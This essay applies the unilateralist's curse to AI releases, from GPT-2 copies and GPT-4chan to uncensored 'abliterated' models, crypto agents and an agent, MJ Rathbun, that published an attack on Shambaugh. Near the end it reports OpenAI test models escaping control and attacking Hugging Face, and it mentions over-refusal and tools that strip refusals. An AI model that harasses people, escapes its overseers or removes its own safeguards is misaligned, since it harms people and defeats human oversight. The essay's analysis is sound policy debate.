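The unilateralist's curse arises when people overestimate the benefits of acting. MJ Rathbun's operator apparently never considered attacking Shambaugh, so they can't have overestimated the benefits of doing it. Most of the other actors did think about their actions beforehand. The table briefly answers the five questions for each episode. The answers about motive are the least certain because they rely mostly on what people said about themselves.

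| Episode | Aimed at the common good? | Could many others have acted? | Was one act enough? | Could anyone undo it? | Knew of objections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy's GPT-2 copy, 2019 (withheld) | Largely | Several groups | It would have been | Not once published | Yes, and asked for them |
| Gokaslan and Cohen's GPT-2 copy, 2019 | Yes, by their account | Several groups | Yes | No | Yes, OpenAI's public ones |
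| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Partly; also a prank | Yes, with months of work | Yes | Bots yes, copies no | Expected some |
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Unknown | Yes, anyone with the files | Yes | No | Probably; Meta restricted access |
| ChaosGPT, 2023 | Probably not | Yes | No; the agent was too weak | Yes, apart from its tweets | Had a warning on the screen |
| Hartford's uncensored models, 2023 | Yes, by his account | Yes; some already had | Yes | No | Yes, and dismissed them |
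| Truth Terminal, 2024 | Partly; also art | Yes | No; it needed followers and buyers | Account yes, losses no | Unclear |
| Spore.fun, 2024 | Partly; also publicity | A few skilled teams | No; it needed buyers | Agents yes, losses no | Unclear |
| Heretic, 2025 | Yes, by Weidmann's account | Some skilled hobbyists | Yes | No | Yes |
| Automaton, 2026 | Partly; also business | Some skilled developers | No; users had to start and fund agents | Servers yes, code no | Unclear |
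| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | Yes, but carelessly | Yes | Yes | Agent yes, attack only in part | Only after the attack |
| Abliteration's service, 2026 | Doubtful; it sells access | Yes; some already had | Yes | Yes, by closing it | Unclear |

The Brown students' copy of GPT-2, Hartford's models and Heretic come closest to fitting the unilateralist's curse. In each case, people who believed they were serving the public made an irreversible release on their own judgement, although others thought such releases unwise. Leahy's copy of GPT-2 would belong with them if he had published it.

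The crypto agents fit less well because they could do little until other people sent money. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that might have minds, describes a wider version of the curse in which an act needs two people. If twenty people can act and each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving, the chance that at least one approves is 64%, but the chance that at least two do is only 26%. An agent that needs hundreds of buyers should be safer still, but buyers hoping for a quick profit are not judging whether the agent is good for the world.

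The curse also requires that the act do more harm than good, and for most of these episodes nobody can say with confidence whether it did. The students' release meets the other conditions well, but GPT-2 did little visible damage and their dataset was useful to other researchers, so their optimistic estimate may have been right. Even if it was, their way of deciding was not safe, because a person who publishes whenever the benefits seem to outweigh the harm will sometimes be badly wrong.

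### Motives and the remedies that suit them

Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen, Hartford, Weidmann and Ayrey all gave public-spirited reasons at some length. Such reasons are easy to give, so the way people respond to criticism is better evidence of their sincerity. Leahy changed his plan, while Hartford declared his own argument correct. This doesn't prove that Hartford was insincere, because sincere people also become attached to their projects.

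That attachment makes the curse worse. The basic model assumes that people are as likely to underestimate an act's value as to overestimate it, but *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that people tend to favour ideas they came up with. The harmful act used earlier had a true value of −1 and a typical error of 1. If five people judge it without bias, there is a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead. If each overestimates its value by half a typical error on average, the chance rises to 84%.

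Hartford's case raises a further difficulty, because he denied that everyone shares the same idea of the common good. If a Christian and an atheist want different chatbots, neither has made an error that pooling their information would correct. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes the same point about Galileo and the Catholic Church, who disagreed about values as well as astronomy. The curse therefore has little bearing on whether a model should write erotica or take sides in politics. It applies to whether a model should help with fraud or poisoning, since Hartford agreed that such help was not a worthy goal. The disagreement in those cases is about facts, chiefly how much an uncensored model helps a criminal and how much refusals harm everyone else.

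Fun, money and attention explain more in other cases. Kilcher's motives are hard to classify. According to Fortune (2022), he defended GPT-4chan by saying that users were still discussing what happens when AIs interact with people on the site. He also called it a prank, and a press report in the AI Incident Database says that many researchers saw it as an attention-seeking stunt. Kilcher makes a living from educational videos, so all of these descriptions could be true. ChaosGPT's operator seems to have wanted an audience, and Abliteration wants customers. The builders of Spore.fun and Automaton had research aims or beliefs about the future of AI, but their agents also brought them business.

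MJ Rathbun's operator, who had a useful goal and no apparent wish to hurt anyone, was careless.

Deference to others works only on people who care whether they are right about the common good. Even modest checking can help them. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* imagines ten organisations that each have a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful plan, which leaves a 35% chance that all of them refrain. If internal criticism lowered the error rate to 7% and outside criticism lowered it further to 3%, the chance that all refrain would rise to 74%. By my arithmetic, internal criticism alone would raise it only to 48%.

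Someone who wants money or attention needs a different incentive, such as the risk of losing an account, a payment service or a legal case. If Abliteration heard that other companies had declined to sell the same product, it would only learn that it had fewer competitors. Careless people mostly need safer defaults. Auto-GPT asked for approval at each step unless the user turned this off. The attack on Shambaugh might have been prevented if OpenClaw had required similar approval before an agent first published something about a named person. An approval step would not have stopped an operator who approves everything without reading it, so liability matters too.

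### Whether someone else would have done it

Gokaslan and Cohen, Hartford and Ayrey all defended themselves partly by saying that what they did was coming anyway. The model can test this defence. One person's restraint prevents an act only if everybody else refrains too, and when N people can act and each approves with probability p, the chance that none of the others acts is

(1 − p)^(N − 1)

With p = 0.05, this probability is 81% for a group of five, 38% for twenty, 0.6% for a hundred and close to zero for a large public. So when a person uses Heretic on a popular model, it is usually true that someone else would have done it anyway. In a group of twenty, someone else would still probably have acted, but a 38% chance of preventing serious harm is well worth having.

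When people in a community think alike, the formula overstates both the danger and the chance that someone else will act if one person refrains. If a thousand hobbyists judge like thirty independent people, one person's restraint has about a 23% chance of preventing the act, while the formula for a thousand gives almost no chance.

The other groups that OpenAI knew had copied GPT-2 were all keeping their full-size copies private, which also weakens the replaceability argument. Each additional group gave the students more evidence that competent people thought publication unwise, or at least premature. To rely on replaceability, the students had to assume that some of these groups would soon change their minds. Two teams did release comparable models within weeks, but the students' release may have made this easier by removing the main reason to wait.

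Shlegeris's argument to Leahy about customs matters here because the formula treats p as fixed, but p depends partly on what people see others do. If a custom of restraint lowered p from 5% to 1% in a group of twenty, each person's chance of preventing the harmful act by refraining would rise from 38% to 83%. So restraint is more effective when others practise it, and each person who breaks the custom makes it less effective for the rest. Custom alone is much too weak for a large public. With a thousand people, p would have to fall to about one in 1,400 before one person's restraint had even a 50% chance of preventing the act.

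Even when someone else is certain to act, acting sooner can matter. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that if the inventors of the machine gun had not invented it, someone else would have done so slightly later. The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. The students probably made a full-size GPT-2 available a few weeks sooner, which mattered little because few people were trying to misuse it. If a model can attack software, delaying it by a few weeks could let defenders repair thousands of flaws. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* adds that a person who would act much earlier than anyone else should take that as a sign that it is too early.

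A better or easier tool, such as Weidmann's, affects whether an altered model is published as well as when. In the earlier example, one in a hundred people able to alter a model would wrongly publish it. If only 50 specialists can alter it, each has a 61% chance of preventing publication by refraining. If 1,000 people can, the chance is about 0.004%. Weidmann must have been less replaceable than his users, because far fewer people were able and willing to write such a program. Somebody else would probably have automated abliteration eventually, but perhaps less well, for fewer models, or without making it free.

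### Objections to the curse

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so they would have voted against it. In the earlier draft, Bostrom and colleagues also admit that, under their principle, it seems Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing.

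They reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse usefully counteracted their deference. Another possibility is luck, since the history of science could amount to one very large bet on innovation that happened to succeed, rather than thousands of separate bets. On the Ellsberg case, they answer that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the leak.

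The second reply is the most useful for judging AI hobbyists, because it depends on whether their surroundings discourage lone acts too much. In Galileo's day a dissenter risked prison. Hartford, by contrast, got a grant that, according to 404 Media, was meant to let developers work "without the pressure to generate financial returns", and Weidmann's users can publish anonymously on a free site. These hobbyists face very little discouragement, so there is little excess caution for the curse to offset. The spy example in WizardLM's data suggests that companies sometimes train models to refuse too much, but it doesn't follow that hobbyists are too cautious about publishing.

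Including more people in the vote helps Hartford's case less than Ellsberg's. The American public had an obvious claim to know about a war fought in its name. The people affected by an uncensored model include novelists who want it and future victims of fraud who don't, and no one has asked them. Weidmann could fairly answer that a vote among AI companies would be biased too, since they profit from keeping models closed. The 2013 draft discusses a similar problem, using the example of a cartel of mafia bosses whom society would prefer not to cooperate well. But doubts about the companies' motives are a reason to ask other people, such as independent security researchers, before acting.

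David Hornbein goes further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, arguing that lone action has usually been beneficial. His examples include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. He thinks a general principle of conformity would add to the many pressures that already hold back progress. He also thinks altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor in areas like weapons technology, where people already understand the dangers. On his view, anyone who wants to stop an act should argue from the specific harms it would cause.

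Free software supports part of his case. Volunteers who never asked permission wrote much of the software that everyone now uses, and the freedom that let Weidmann publish Heretic also lets Shambaugh and his colleagues give away matplotlib. But Schindler and Tubman took most of the risk themselves. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests that lone action can be good when the actor bears the burden and everyone benefits, or when any damage is small and easy to reverse. A program like matplotlib fits this description, but a published model with its refusals removed does not, because almost none of the harm falls on the publisher if a stranger misuses it.

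Hornbein's demand for specific harms is reasonable, and critics of these releases have often failed to meet it. Kilcher asked for one concrete example and did not get it. People who warned early about GPT-2 and LLaMA described plausible harms that mostly did not occur. The demand works less well for a new ability, because the files are already out by the time anyone can document the harm. Critics can still be specific in advance by testing what a model does, as Epoch AI's researchers did when they had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on Firefox.

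Another objection is that rational people would not fall for the curse, because they would allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic. Suppose that fifteen people each judge correctly three times in four, that the act is as likely to be good as harmful, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If everyone follows their own judgement, a harmful act goes ahead 99% of the time. Fully rational people who couldn't communicate would each act on only about 15% of their favourable judgements, chosen at random. A harmful act would then go ahead 43% of the time and a good one 82% of the time. Adding more people would barely change the 43%, so a harmful act would no longer become almost certain as the group grew. A majority vote would still do much better, approving a harmful act less than 2% of the time.

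There is evidence that some people make this correction. Economists found that companies bidding in American federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse remarkably well. But these companies had money at stake and could learn from earlier auctions, and most people who release a model have neither advantage. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments that tested this directly with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers and AI researchers. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information. People often acted when the expected result looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known something they did not. Overall, they acted too often.

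Lewis and colleagues also found that people disliked being solely to blame for a bad outcome, and sometimes refused to act even when acting looked desirable. This reduced the excess of lone acts when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Leahy's situation was similar, and he told Shevlane that he did not want to be the first to break the custom. An anonymous user who publishes one altered model among thousands has much less reason to fear blame.

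Armstrong responds that institutions already catch many mistakes. This applies better to agents, which several people can usually stop, than to models that people have already downloaded. Armstrong thinks small companies need to worry less about the curse than large ones, because regulators can more easily deal with a small company's product afterwards. That reasoning fits Abliteration, which a court could close, but not a hobbyist, who may be smaller than any company but whose files stay in circulation whatever a regulator does. Armstrong's example of leaded petrol is closer to the hobbyist's case, since governments in the 1920s had no effective way to catch the pollution it caused, and he concludes that its designer should have taken much more care.

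### What changed anyone's conduct

Persuasion clearly worked in one case, when Leahy decided to withhold his copy of GPT-2. Few others announced their plans and asked for objections, but there were some missed opportunities to persuade them. Gokaslan and Cohen wrote to GPT-2's developers several times with technical questions, and a reply could have started a conversation about publication. Fortune (2022) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the company would probably have tried to discourage the bots if Kilcher had asked. Nobody knows whether either attempt would have worked.

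Condemnation has been less effective. It came after Kilcher's bots had finished, and it did not lead him to retract his defence. Dustin Tran, the Google Brain scientist whom Analytics India Magazine quotes on "pitchfork behaviour", opposed the unrestricted use of GPT-4chan but wanted a more civil and practical response than a public letter against one person. Public anger may have helped to bring MJ Rathbun's operator forward, but the agent went quiet only after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. His direct request seems more likely than the outcry to have caused this.

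Hosting rules changed what people could download more than what they wanted to do, and users kept sharing copies of GPT-4chan and of the models Civitai banned. Civitai gave way to pressure from its payment processors, which suggests that pressure works best on companies with something to lose. Rules could still achieve more than they have, because five accounts supply most downloads of altered models. A host that persuaded or restricted those five could make the models less convenient to get, at least for a while.

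A culture that values openness has probably influenced more people than the other three, mostly by encouraging release. It gave Gokaslan and Cohen a reason to publish, Hartford an audience and a sponsor, and Weidmann a large community of users. *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares people who use open-weight models to free farmers and people who use a company's model to serfs, because users can own an open-weight model, while a company's model remains subject to the company's rules. It also acknowledges that open weights remove any gatekeeper who might stop criminals.

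This culture also complicates the advice to follow customs. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, most researchers published their models, and Google had fully released a similar model, BERT, less than six months earlier. The digital rights group EFF therefore called OpenAI's decision "unilateral" and said it endangered the custom of open publication. By that reasoning, Leahy would have been following custom by publishing. But Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to a custom only if the curse would disappear when everyone did so. A custom of publishing everything can't make the curse disappear, because it removes the hesitation that might stop a harmful release.

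Organisations with internal review have done better in some ways. OpenAI's staged release gave researchers about nine months to study GPT-2, though it now looks too cautious for that model. But internal review cannot protect a model after release, and staff can skip it. Z.ai's extra safeguards for GLM-5.3 lasted only days, and Microsoft's researchers skipped a required test of WizardLM 2.

Organisations can also cause larger accidents than hobbyists, because they have stronger models and more computers. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face. The company and two independent firms published technical reports on the incident the following month, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), though OpenAI left some questions unanswered. MJ Rathbun's operator released an unsigned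 statement and no logs. OpenAI was easier to identify and question afterwards than the operator, but its reviews had not prevented the attack. A fair comparison would also count the releases and experiments that internal reviews stopped, but companies seldom publish those.
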